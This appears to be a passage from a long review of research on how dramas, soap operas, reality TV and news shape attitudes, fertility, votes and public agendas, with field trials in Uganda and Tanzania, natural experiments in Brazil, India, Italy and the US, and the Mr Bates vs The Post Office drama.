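A later Ugandan trial was much larger, and the researchers did more to hide its purpose. *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020) describes the film festivals they organised in 112 villages in 2016. More than 10,000 adults came to see six Hollywood films, shown one a week. In randomly chosen villages, the intermissions included three dramas of 4.5 to 8 minutes each. In the first two, a woman's neighbour and family know that her husband beats her but say nothing, and she dies. In the third, a woman in another village tells her parents, who get help, and the marriage improves.

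Interviewers visited two and eight months later with what they presented as an unrelated opinion poll. Viewers of the dramas were no less likely than other filmgoers to say that a man has good reason to hit a wife who disobeys him. But women who saw the dramas were more willing to report violence, by 9 percentage points after two months and 13 points after eight, while men changed much less. At eight months, 16% of women in the control group said they would report a cousin's severe beating to the police, and the dramas raised this by 13 points.

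The dramas seem to have worked by changing what women expected to happen if they reported violence. Almost two thirds of women in the control group thought that reporting would bring social punishment, such as being known as a gossip, and the dramas reduced this belief by 18%. *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas* (Cooper, Green and Wilke, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment which suggests that the dramas also made accusations more credible, which could give people more confidence to come forward.

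The share of women in households with recent violence also fell, by an estimated 5 percentage points over six months. That would be a remarkable effect for less than half an hour of drama. The figure relies on women's own reports, and one of the three measures of violence was not in the original analysis plan, so there is reason for caution. But if the dramas made women more open about violence, reported violence should have risen, which makes a change in how women answered a less likely explanation for the fall.

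The result also depended on what the dramas tried to change. In 2015, Green and colleagues piloted videos that presented violence against women as illegal and wrong, and two months later found no significant change in attitudes. The later dramas succeeded by changing what people expected to happen to a woman who spoke up, even though opinions about violence stayed the same.

The screenings also had limited reach. Hollywood films came to the village for six weeks, but only 1,156 of the 5,534 adults interviewed at two months, about a fifth, said they had attended a screening.

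### Narrow effects in Tanzania

The Tanzanian radio drama about HIV from the first section had similarly uneven effects. Researchers invited 1,200 people in 30 villages to hear either a two-hour version of it or an unrelated drama. Two weeks later, people invited to the HIV drama were 12 percentage points more likely to rank HIV medicine among their top two priorities for the village, and 16 points more likely to support a hypothetical candidate who promised better access to it. They knew slightly more about HIV but were no more willing to work or live with someone who had it.

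This is stronger evidence for a shift in priorities than the meta-analysis offers, and it was published too late for the meta-analysis to include. But listeners did not answer the follow-up in secret, so they may have felt obliged to show concern about HIV. The drama was also still fresh in their minds.

*The effect of radio dramas on willingness to report intimate partner violence* (SantaMaria, Ringo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that found a narrow effect. About half of 1,009 Tanzanian villagers, each alone with an interviewer, listened to a 90-second drama in which a woman decides to report her violent husband to the police after her friends promise support. In the control group, about one in ten people said a woman in this position should go to the police. The drama raised that share by 8.9 percentage points, a persuasion rate of about 10%.

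The listeners had picked up the particular action that the heroine took, but they were no more likely to recommend going to the village chairperson, whom villagers turn to more often. They were also no more willing to report violence that they witnessed themselves. Their views on whether violence is acceptable did not change, nor did their beliefs about what other women would do.

The rise from 10% to 19% is about 0.4 SD on the bell-curve conversion, well above the average for field trials. But SantaMaria and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the drama, in the same interview, so the result is closer to a laboratory finding.

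Stories can also teach lessons that their makers didn't intend. In another Tanzanian trial in the collection by Rahmani and colleagues, researchers encouraged secondary-school students to watch either an 11-part television series about entrepreneurs or a film broadcast at the same time. The series made students more interested in business but also discouraged investment in schooling.

Well-meant dramas on serious subjects fairly often fail to produce a clear improvement. Peterman (2025), in *Edutainment to prevent violence against women and children*, reviewed 21 rigorous studies and found that 71% reported a promising improvement in attitudes or norms. Of the 11 that measured violent behaviour, 64% reported a reduction. Harmful effects were rare, though several studies got different results for different groups or at different times. These percentages count successes and don't measure their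 size, so the average effect could still be small.

### Listening alone or together

The audiences in Rwanda and Uganda heard or watched the dramas in groups. This may matter because people in a group also learn that their neighbours have heard the story. Someone who privately dislikes a custom may be more willing to oppose it once everyone knows that everyone has heard the case against it.

Eric Arias tested this idea in a small Mexican community in 2013, in a study summarised by Kumar, in *How Media Influence Social Norms*. He used an hour-long audio soap opera that followed a violent husband and emphasised that local people thought violence against women was wrong. A loudspeaker broadcast it to part of the community, and some households there were also invited to hear it at a public meeting. Beyond the loudspeaker's range, some households were privately invited to listen to it on CD.

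People invited to the meeting were more likely than those invited to listen privately to say that the community found such violence unacceptable, and more willing to sign a petition for a support group. The loudspeaker alone worked about as well as the meeting, while the CD had no detectable effect. Kumar also reports that people invited to the meeting were more likely to expect violence to increase. They may have become more aware of it, or they may have expected men to retaliate when women stood up for themselves.

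The study had only 340 participants in one community, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of private listening. Terrain determined which households could hear the loudspeaker, and these may have differed from the rest in other ways. The soap opera also included direct statements about what listeners' neighbours thought, which most fiction doesn't.

A far larger trial in Nigeria also varied the social side of viewing. It included 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations, according to J-PAL's *MTV Shuga*, a summary of research by Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco. Rahmani and colleagues report that one group watched eight episodes of *Shuga*, a television drama about HIV. A second group also saw clips about the opinions of viewers in other communities, a third could bring up to two friends, and the control group got a placebo. Green and colleagues cite the Nigerian and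 Mexican work as evidence that such dramas can change attitudes to violence against women in certain subgroups, which is a more limited claim than a shift in the whole audience.

Private listening can clearly have some effect, since the 90-second Tanzanian drama changed people's advice when they heard it alone. But it may not be able to change beliefs about other people. A film watched alone on a phone might therefore do little to perceived norms, unless it's such a hit that viewers assume everyone they know has seen it. No trial has directly tested whether a hit film can change norms this way, and the pooled effect on norms is close to zero, so this remains a guess.

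### How quickly the effects fade

When a study measured the same people both soon after a drama and much later, the effect nearly always shrank. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 SD in immediate measurements and 0.199 SD in those taken one week to two years later, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But the later measurements came mostly from different studies, with different stories and audiences, so comparing the two averages is a poor way to tell whether effects last.

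The effect was also smaller at follow-up in the health studies. Doré and colleagues found 0.32 SD straight after the drama and 0.23 SD at follow-up, again leaving out the outlier. This comparison has the same weakness, since many studies measured the effect at only one of those times.

The Ugandan women are an exception, as they were at least as willing to report violence after eight months as after two. This may be because daily life can reinforce a changed expectation in a way that it doesn't reinforce a new opinion about a distant topic. If a few women speak up and their neighbours believe them, others have a reason to do the same even if they have forgotten the film.

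A successful television series can run for a decade and could keep renewing its effect over that time, but the trials can't show how large the cumulative effect would be. Paluck's listeners followed their drama for a year, longer than any other audience described here.

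## What changed when entertainment reached whole populations?

Economists have used natural experiments to estimate how entertainment affected millions of people, mostly by comparing places that got a television signal early with places that got it late. They have found changes in how many children people have and how they vote. The changes are usually small in any one year or election, and some of the estimates are in serious dispute.

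### Comparing changes

Towns that get television early usually differ from towns that get it late. They may be richer or closer to a big city, and either could affect how people live and think. Economists therefore compare how much the two groups of towns changed, a method they call difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in towns that got the signal) − (change in towns that did not)

Suppose women in the early towns have 3.0 children on average before television and 2.6 afterwards, while the average elsewhere falls from 4.0 to 3.7 over the same years. The gap afterwards is 1.1 children, but 1.0 of that existed before television. The average fell by 0.4 in the early towns and by 0.3 elsewhere, so the estimated effect of television is 0.1 fewer children per woman.

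The calculation assumes that birth rates in the early towns would also have fallen by 0.3 without television, which nobody can observe. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019) argue in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* that researchers should explain why the groups differed, and why the same cause would not also make them change at different speeds. If the early towns were richer, their birth rates might have been falling faster anyway. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the signal arrived. Kahn-Lang and Lang consider this check suggestive but inconclusive, because trends that matched can diverge later, and a test that finds no significant difference may have had too little data.

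It can also be unclear what counts as an equal change. In an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, the share in the comparison group rises from 80% to 82%. A second group that started at 50% might be expected to gain the same two points and reach 52%. But the comparison group's rise also equals a tenth of the 20% who remained, and the same rate would take the second group to 55%. The bell curve used earlier gives about 53%. If the second group watched a series and reached 54%, the series's estimated effect would be a gain of two points under the first assumption and a loss of one under the second.

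A transmitter brings news, advertisements and foreign films as well as drama, and watching replaces other evening activities, so researchers need evidence about content to attribute an effect to one kind of programme. These studies also usually estimate the average effect on everyone in an area, including people who never watch, so they understate the effect on viewers.

### Soap operas and births in Brazil

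Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) examined whether the country's soap operas, or novelas, had contributed to the fall in fertility.

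Rede Globo, a television network, made nearly all of Brazil's novelas. It began broadcasting in 1965, and the military government promoted it as a way of unifying the country. A typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers from every social class. Globo spent about $125,000 on an episode, roughly fifteen times as much as Mexico's Televisa.

Families in the novelas were small. La Ferrara and colleagues (2008), in a draft of the same study, coded 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular slots between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Some of the novela writers opposed the dictatorship and wanted to spread new ideas about women's freedom, but the novelas did not explicitly deal with family planning. The families were small partly because a novela usually follows four or five of them, and larger families would give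 the audience too many characters to keep track of.

La Ferrara and colleagues divided the country into 3,659 areas. Globo's signal reached 4 of them in 1970, 1,300 by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991. Governments gave out television licences largely as political favours, which helps the study because such favours have little to do with how many children voters want. But Globo still reached the most developed regions first, where families were already smaller.

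When La Ferrara and colleagues controlled only for the national trend, women in areas with Globo had 0.3 fewer births each. When they also controlled for each area's permanent characteristics, the gap shrank to about 0.03, compared with an average of 2.67 births. About nine tenths of the original gap therefore came from differences between areas that television had not caused.

They also estimated a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year, using the ages of the children living with her at the 1991 census to work out past births. The chance was 0.5 percentage points (5%) lower where Globo was available, according to the published result quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). That reduction is about the same as the one associated with an extra 1.6 years of schooling for the woman, and slightly smaller than the one reported in the drafts.

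A fall from 10% to 9.5% in a woman's chance of giving birth is hardly noticeable in a single year. On the bell-curve conversion, it is a shift of about 0.03 SD, well below the average of 0.112 SD in field trials of dramas, though the Brazilian figure includes women who had no television. But the effect recurred every year. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, half a point a year adds up to about 0.18 fewer births per woman, or roughly one fewer child for every six women. That is about 6% of the fall in fertility between 1970 and 1991, close to the 7% of the overall decline that Conversable Economist gives as the study's own estimate. Even if that estimate is right, more than nine tenths of the decline had other causes.

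The effect was larger among poorer and less educated women, who had fewer chances to learn about other ways of life from books or from friends with small families. La Ferrara and colleagues found no significant effect among women aged 15 to 24, but an 8% reduction among those aged 25 to 34 and an 11% reduction among those aged 35 to 44. This fits the pattern of Brazil's fertility decline, in which women kept having their first child at about the same age but stopped having children sooner.

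The timing also supports a causal effect. In the ten years before Globo arrived in an area, births there were not falling unusually fast. They dropped when the signal came and stayed at the lower level, so it is unlikely that Globo merely followed existing declines. The sudden drop is a little puzzling, however, because portrayals of family life would presumably change people's wishes gradually. Something else that arrived at about the same time, such as a new road, could produce a similar drop.

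### Was it the novelas?

Children's names give some evidence that Brazilians took ideas from the novelas and didn't just watch television. For a random sample of 366 areas, La Ferrara and colleagues listed the twenty most common first names among schoolchildren, most of them born in 1994, and compared them with the names of the leading characters in that year's novelas. At least one name matched in 33% of the areas with Globo and in 8.5% of the areas without it. Novela characters tend to have unusual names, so few matches would happen by chance. Only 47 areas lacked Globo, so the 8.5% is just four areas, but the difference is still statistically significant. The matches don't show that parents also copied the size of the characters' families.

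SBT, a rival to Globo that started in 1980, relied heavily on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. If television in general reduced births, by keeping couples busy in the evening or by advertising things to buy, SBT should have reduced them too. La Ferrara and colleagues found no significant effect from SBT's arrival, but its audience was smaller than Globo's, so they could have missed a small effect.

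The best evidence comes from changes in the novelas. Births fell more in the years after a novela in which the heroine rose in society, and more among women within four years of the heroine's age. Heroines were young in some years and middle-aged in others, so a steady trend such as rising income can't easily explain this pattern. But La Ferrara and colleagues call their evidence on content only suggestive, because the novelas always arrived together with the rest of Globo's programmes.

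### Cable television in India

In India, television seemed to change views much faster. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, used survey interviews with rural women from three successive years. After cable television arrived in a village, women there reported more independence and found domestic violence less acceptable, and fewer wanted their next child to be a son.

The survey covered 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, but the estimates depend on the 21 that got cable during those years. Women in the survey said whether a husband would be justified in beating his wife in each of six situations, such as when she cooked badly or neglected her children. The arrival of cable reduced by 0.16 the average number of situations in which women thought a beating was justified. It also raised the share of women with a say in major household purchases by 8 percentage points. Both changes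 appeared within about a year.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, obtained mostly the same results from the same data but doubted the interpretation. They found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six situations. The published study described a wife whose parents failed to provide the expected jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without this question, the effect on acceptance of violence falls from 0.16 to 0.11 situations and is only marginally significant. Cable also made no difference to whether women rejected beating in all six situations.

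Cable had almost no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. Its arrival reduced the number of situations in which women with some education accepted violence by 0.32, compared with about 0.06 for uneducated women. In Brazil, by contrast, less educated women responded more. Access may explain part of the difference. In villages with cable, only 38% of uneducated women without a television at home watched at least once a week, whereas Brazil's novelas reached every class.

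In Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, criticised the reanalysis, accusing Iversen and Palmer-Jones of trying many analyses and stressing the few that weakened the result. He called their decision to drop a question arbitrary and saw little change in the findings without that question. He also counted 54 tests on subgroups in one table, with no correction for the chance that some would look significant by luck. He quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of building the measure of violence made the effect lose significance. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supports research on development programmes, had backed and published an earlier version of the reanalysis. In a later post on Development Impact, it said that it did not regard the reanalysis as proving or disproving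 the original study.

Özler's objections are fair, but they don't solve the more basic problem that 21 villages provide little information. Iversen and Palmer-Jones simulated surveys of this design and found that such surveys would usually miss effects of the size reported. When a survey is that imprecise, only overestimates tend to reach significance. The standard error on acceptance of violence was 0.073, so an estimate had to be at least 0.14 to be significant. If the true effect was 0.08, any significant result would have overstated it by about 75% or more.

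It is also unclear how the change happened. *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones's earlier version of the reanalysis, found that women in homes without a television gained independence too. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or picked up new ideas from women who watched. Something else may also have been changing in those villages. Jensen and Oster's study doesn't use information on what the channels showed, so it can't separate the influence of soap operas from that of news or advertising.

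### A reality show and teenage births

MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, which began in June 2009, followed American teenagers through pregnancy and the first months with a baby. As a reality show, it is further from fiction than a novela, but it reached viewers as entertainment. The economists Kearney and Levine estimated in 2015 that the show had reduced teenage births by 4.3%, and they restated their case in a reply to critics, *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016). Few teenagers give birth in any one year, so even the full 4.3% reduction would affect well under one girl in a hundred.

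Comparing viewers of MTV's *16 and Pregnant* with other teenagers could mislead, because those who chose to watch might already have been worried about pregnancy. Kearney and Levine instead used MTV's popularity before the show existed to predict how many teenagers in each of 205 television markets would watch it. After the show began in June 2009, teen births fell more in the markets where MTV had been popular.

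Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016) reproduced these results but argued that the markets had not been on parallel trends. The original data started in 2005. When they went back to 1999, they found that births in the markets where MTV was popular had already been falling faster for part of the 2000s. They also reran the analysis as if the show had started in earlier years, and often found an "effect" even though the show did not yet exist.

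One remedy is to let each market follow its own curved trend and look for a further drop when the show began. The table shows how the estimated change in teenage births per ratings point depends on this choice and on the years included.

| Years of data | Same trend in all markets | Separate trend for each market |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 (original study) | −2.4% | −1.6% |
| 2003–2011 | −3.1% | −1.7% |
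| 2001–2012 | −3.7% | −0.8% (not significant) |
| 1999–2013 | −3.6% | −1.4% |

Kearney and Levine see this as support, since every estimate is negative and all but one are significant. They argue that ten years of earlier data include too many unrelated changes, and that births fell clearly below their earlier trend just when the show started. They also ran their own test with a false starting date in 2008 and found no significant effect.

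That test offers limited reassurance, because the false show had an estimated effect more than a third as large as the real one, and the margin of error was too wide to tell the two apart with any confidence. Kahn-Lang and Lang use this dispute to warn against treating a failure to find different trends as proof that the trends were the same. The estimates with separate trends also vary a good deal. Of 18 false starting dates before the real one, three produced an estimate larger in magnitude than the real −1.6%, two showing a fall in births and one a rise. The 18 tests share much of their data, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that a result of this size could be noise.

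If the rest of the calculation stays the same, the estimates with separate trends would reduce the original 4.3% to between 1.4% and 3.2%. An effect in that range is plausible, but so is no effect.

The proposed explanation has also lost support. Kearney and Levine found that Google searches and tweets about birth control increased when the show was on, and they summarized many of the tweets as "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control." *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, by Jaeger and colleagues, found that the link disappeared or even reversed once the periods between new episodes were included. Kearney and Levine regard the social media evidence as secondary, and teenagers could change their minds without tweeting. But without this evidence, the case depends almost entirely on birth rates whose earlier trends remain in dispute.

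### Votes, lynchings and the American Dream

Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network spread unevenly across Italy in the early 1980s, showing films, soap operas and quiz shows but at first no news. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that received it early with similar places that received it later. When Berlusconi first stood for election in 1994, his party's vote share was about one percentage point higher where Mediaset had arrived early, and an advantage persisted over five elections.

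The programmes seem to have had this effect without carrying a political message. The effect was concentrated among the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. Durante and his co-authors found that people who had watched Mediaset as children had weaker cognitive skills as adults and took less interest in civic life, and they argue that this made Berlusconi's simple slogans more appealing. Older viewers apparently grew attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset added news that favoured its owner. An entertainment-only broadcaster could not influence older viewers this way because it would have no news service.

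The one-point difference measures only the effect of earlier access. By 1994 nearly all Italians could watch Mediaset, and any effect it had equally on the whole country would not appear in the comparison. The channels' total influence could therefore have been larger, but this study can't show whether it was.

A single film can also have serious consequences if it moves a small number of people to act. *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrayed the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and Black men as a threat to white women. It toured the United States for five years, reaching different counties at different times. Desmond Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived in a county. Counties on the tour also had more Klan support in the 1920s, and more hate groups and hate crimes a century later.

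The rise in attacks in the first month is the more convincing result, because it compares the same county shortly before and after the film came. Such attacks were rare, however, so even a fivefold rise involved few events. To study the later growth of the Klan, Ang had to compare different counties. He used the locations of theatres that existed before the film, but towns with theatres were probably larger and better connected, which could have affected the Klan's growth regardless of the film. The Klan was also refounded in the year of the film's release and used it to attract recruits, so people stirred up by the story had an organisation to join.

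Most popular programmes don't promote such a cause, but they may still give a slanted picture of society. Eunji Kim (2023), in *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, studied American shows in which ordinary people win money or success through talent and effort. In her experiments, people who watched these shows became more confident that hard work leads to prosperity, and in national surveys regular viewers held this belief more strongly than others. The experiments rule out the possibility that the survey result only reflects optimists liking such programmes, but they measure what people say soon after watching. Kim's findings make it likely that the genre helps sustain belief in the American Dream, but they don't show how much weaker that belief would be without these shows.

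### Where the lasting effects came from

Brazil and Italy, the two cases with the best evidence of lasting change in a whole population, both involved years of viewing. A 5% reduction in births would have meant little if it had lasted only one season. Viewers in both countries also had few alternatives. Globo dominated Brazilian television until the early 1990s, so a woman watching a popular evening drama was almost certainly seeing Globo's idea of a family, as were most of her neighbours. If five networks of similar size had each shown a different kind of family, their effects might have partly cancelled out.

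The novelas, and the programmes Kim studied, also showed a way of life and seldom argued for it. Viewers have little reason to object to a heroine who happens to have one child. This fits the theory that stories persuade by giving people less to argue with, but it is harder to reconcile with the randomised trials of dramas, which found almost no average effect on perceived norms. Perhaps one drama is too little to change a person's sense of what is normal, but years of nightly viewing are enough. Or the novelas may have worked mainly through ambition, by linking small families with wealth and happiness. The larger fall in births after stories of social success is some evidence for this.

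Two of the other cases don't fit this pattern. *The Birth of a Nation* was a single film. MTV's *16 and Pregnant* had been on the air for only a year and a half when the original data ended, and viewers had hundreds of channels to choose from. The show's effect is more doubtful than the film's, and the film encouraged violence by a minority without necessarily changing what most people thought. With so few cases, it is only a reasonable guess that long exposure and weak competition matter.

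The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers often picked them after something had already changed. Brazil's birth rate had halved, American teenagers were having far fewer babies, and Berlusconi had become prime minister. There have been thousands of hit series, and few economists would spend years studying one that was followed by no obvious change. Even if every estimate here were correct, the typical popular programme would probably have a smaller effect than these did.

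Much of the change was also under way for other reasons. Brazilian women were getting more schooling, and many had access to sterilisation or the pill, so those who came to want a smaller family could often have one. The novelas may have sped up a decline in family size that was happening in many countries. The Brazilian data can't show whether they could have persuaded the same women to have more children despite those pressures.

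## Why do studies of political persuasion find so little, and which beliefs move?

Brazil's novelas probably changed how many children women had, yet American election campaigns spend heavily on advertisements and doorstep visits that change very few votes. Researchers have argued since the 1940s about how far mass media can change minds, and both sides have good evidence. But they have often studied different beliefs, and it is easier for a drama to change opinions about a little-known injustice than for an advertisement to change opinions about a presidential candidate.

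### The limited-effects view

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the presidential campaign. Few people switched candidates, though the researchers had expected newspapers and radio to change votes. The campaign mostly strengthened choices that fitted a voter's class, religion and family. Joseph Klapper reviewed this and similar research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and concluded that media usually reinforce people's existing views.

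Klapper's explanation was that people choose newspapers and programmes that agree with them, and tend to forget opposing messages or interpret them to suit themselves. They also follow the people around them. Lazarsfeld's group found that many voters got their political news second-hand, from acquaintances who followed the campaign closely. But Klapper thought media could be quite effective on new issues, where people had no opinion to defend.

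Critics replied that opposing campaigns might cancel each other out. If each party's advertisements win over one voter in twenty from the other side, surveys show no overall change even though both campaigns work. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because the treated and untreated groups see the same opposing campaign.

### Campaign contact and advertisements

Experiments of this kind have revived the limited-effects view. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements from American campaigns. The table shows the average effects on the vote.

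| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 points | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 points | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

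The first figure means that late contact wins over about one voter in 800. Its interval is narrow largely because of one experiment with letters, which carries roughly 70% of the weight, judging by the margins of error. The other estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. Only two of them come from television advertising, and both are imprecise.

Kalla and Broockman also ran nine studies of their own with a canvassing organisation. Its canvassers asked people at the door which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on that issue. Even these conversations, which were impossible to miss, had no average effect on the vote.

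Contacting voters many months before an election sometimes persuades them, but the effect disappears. In one experiment, early television advertising raised support by 5.4 points when researchers measured it immediately, but they found no detectable effect later. Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters follow the party label, and that by the autumn they have already heard whatever arguments they care to remember. Persuasion works better in ballot measures, where people vote directly on a proposal and there is no party label next to the choices.

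Individual political advertisements do little even when people watch them all the way through. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, with a control group that watched a car insurance advertisement. The political advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions could be due to chance.

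If those ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is plausible for a divisive candidate, the effect was about 0.035 SD. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.276 SD that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories tested online. Coppock and colleagues also questioned people online, immediately after they had watched, so artificial conditions can't explain the gap. But a film is much longer than an advertisement, and viewers had weaker opinions about the subjects of most of the stories than about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton.

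Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hides large effects on a few susceptible people. Independents were no easier to move than committed Democrats or Republicans. Effects vary somewhat more between advertisements than between people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an analysis of 617 advertisements tested on more than 500,000 respondents, found small but meaningful differences, so a campaign can gain something by testing many advertisements and running the best.

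Advertisements seen in daily life don't seem to do better. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed digital advertisements more than 1.1 million times in randomly chosen voting precincts and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

These experiments can't show whether people resist opposing messages or mostly avoid them. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, the same two political scientists, tested this in 2020 by paying people to watch a channel they would normally avoid. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, and offered a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch CNN, its more liberal rival. They used quizzes about the programmes to check that people were watching.

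The 763 participants normally watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). For four weeks in September, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Afterwards, its members were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail (Yale Alumni Magazine). On the bell-curve conversion, these shifts are at least 0.15 SD, slightly more than the average for dramas in field trials.

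Their loyalties changed much less. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", which normally runs from 0 to 100, and that they saw no effect on votes for president. Attitudes to climate change, race and policing also stayed largely the same.

These viewers accepted new facts from a channel they distrusted, which suggests that resistance is weaker than Klapper thought. Avoiding CNN seems to have protected their views more than resisting what it reported. Two months after the payments stopped, most had gone back to Fox News and the changes had faded, though Kalla describes the later data as inconclusive. The study included only people willing to watch CNN for money, and the most hostile viewers may have refused.

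Entertainment may get around this avoidance. Someone who would never choose a liberal news channel may watch a thriller written from a liberal point of view because they enjoy the plot. The experiment used news, so it can't show how much difference this makes.

A month is also short compared with the years people normally spend watching a channel. When Fox News first reached American towns, it added about 0.4 percentage points to the Republican vote share there, so a steady slant can slightly affect even how people vote.

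### The world as television shows it

The rival tradition, cultivation analysis, studies those years of viewing. The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* describes it as the study of how heavy viewing shapes beliefs about the real world. Gerbner was interested more in patterns that recur across many programmes, especially dramas, than in the message of any one programme.

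Researchers first record what appears on television, such as how often characters become victims of violence. They then ask people about real life and check whether heavy viewers' answers are closer to what they see on television than light viewers' answers are. For example, violent crime is far more common in television drama than in most people's lives, so Gerbner expected heavy viewers to overestimate their own chances of being attacked.

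Across 406 separate samples from five decades of such research, the correlation between viewing and television-like beliefs averages 0.107, so differences in viewing account for only about 1% of the differences in belief. But even a weak relation can matter across a population. If the relation were entirely causal and opinion on a question were evenly split, about 54% of people whose viewing is one standard deviation above average would give the television answer, compared with 46% of those one standard deviation below.

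The average has changed little since the 1970s, despite the arrival of hundreds of channels. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) reports a similar figure for social media use, 0.123, and higher figures for exposure to specific types of content.

But viewers choose how much to watch, so watching television may not cause the fear. Frightened people may stay at home and watch more television. People who are ill or out of work have more time to watch, and may also live in places with more crime. A single background factor that correlated at 0.33 with both viewing and fear would produce the whole average correlation.

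Studies that follow people over time suggest that both explanations are partly right. Xu, Li and colleagues, in *Temporal dynamics of media and communication processes*, pooled 103 studies and found support for influence from media to people and from people to their choice of media. Kim's experiments with programmes about ordinary people getting rich also show that entertainment can cause such beliefs, at least briefly. The causal part of the correlation is therefore probably above zero but below 0.107.

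Older estimates may also be too high for today's audiences. *Is time of the essence?* (2026) examined seven theories of media effects using data on more than 525,000 people and found that effect sizes had declined over time. Changes in research methods and technology seem to have contributed.

### Agenda-setting and "Mr Bates"

Media can also make people see an issue as more important without changing their opinions about it, which is called agenda-setting. According to *Media Effects Theories*, a textbook chapter, the importance people give an issue affects which policies governments make, but public interest declines as news coverage does.

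A recent case is *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama that the British television network ITV showed on consecutive nights from 1 January 2024. It tells the true story of Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices. The Post Office accused them of taking money because Horizon, its faulty accounting software, showed shortfalls that didn't exist. It prosecuted more than 700 people, and some went to prison.

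Most of this was already public. According to Evennett's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (2024), *Computer Weekly* reported on the sub-postmasters' cases in 2009, and the High Court ruled in 2019 that the original Horizon system had contained bugs and errors. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. The BBC's *Panorama* and the magazine *Private Eye* had also investigated, according to the BBC's *The power of Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Yet by December 2023, the courts had cleared only 93 of more than 900 people.

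The drama then drew 10.3 million viewers for its last episode, according to the official rating in Jones's *Final episode of Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. ITV later reported an average of 13.1 million viewers, about a fifth of the British population, and BAFTA's *ITV* (2025) puts the eventual audience at 15 million. The higher figures presumably include more people who watched after the first broadcast.

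On 10 January, nine days after the first episode, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a law to clear the sub-postmasters. Parliament passed it in May, overturning hundreds of convictions. This was extraordinary, since overturning convictions is normally left to the courts. The Institute for Government's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* describes "huge public pressure" for action and quotes several lawyers who objected to Parliament taking over the courts' role.

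The drama was not solely responsible for the law, however. Evennett notes that on 14 December 2023 an official advisory board called for all the convictions to be overturned. Five days later, the minister responsible told Parliament that he had already asked for legal advice on what more could be done. The government might have passed a similar law without the drama, but it is hard to believe it would have announced one so quickly.

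The drama changed public opinion of the Post Office as well as the political agenda. The Post Office's score on an index of how people regard well-known brands, run by the polling company YouGov, fell from 22.9 the day before the drama began to 8.4 on 15 January. The 8.4 is a four-week average, and nearly half of those days came before the first episode. If the score had held at 22.9 until then, it must have averaged about −4 afterwards. City AM's *The Post Office is struggling to recover* reports that the score had already fallen from 38.0 in September 2020 to 22.9 before the drama, so the drama caused a sharper fall in two weeks than three years of court rulings and news had.

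People still know about the scandal. In a December 2025 survey reported in IBCA's *Awareness of the Infected Blood Scandal*, 62% said they knew a lot or a fair amount about it, compared with 22% for the infected blood scandal, in which British patients caught HIV and hepatitis from contaminated treatments. But the figure was 63% for the Grenfell Tower fire, which news programmes covered heavily, so an event can become widely known without a hit drama.

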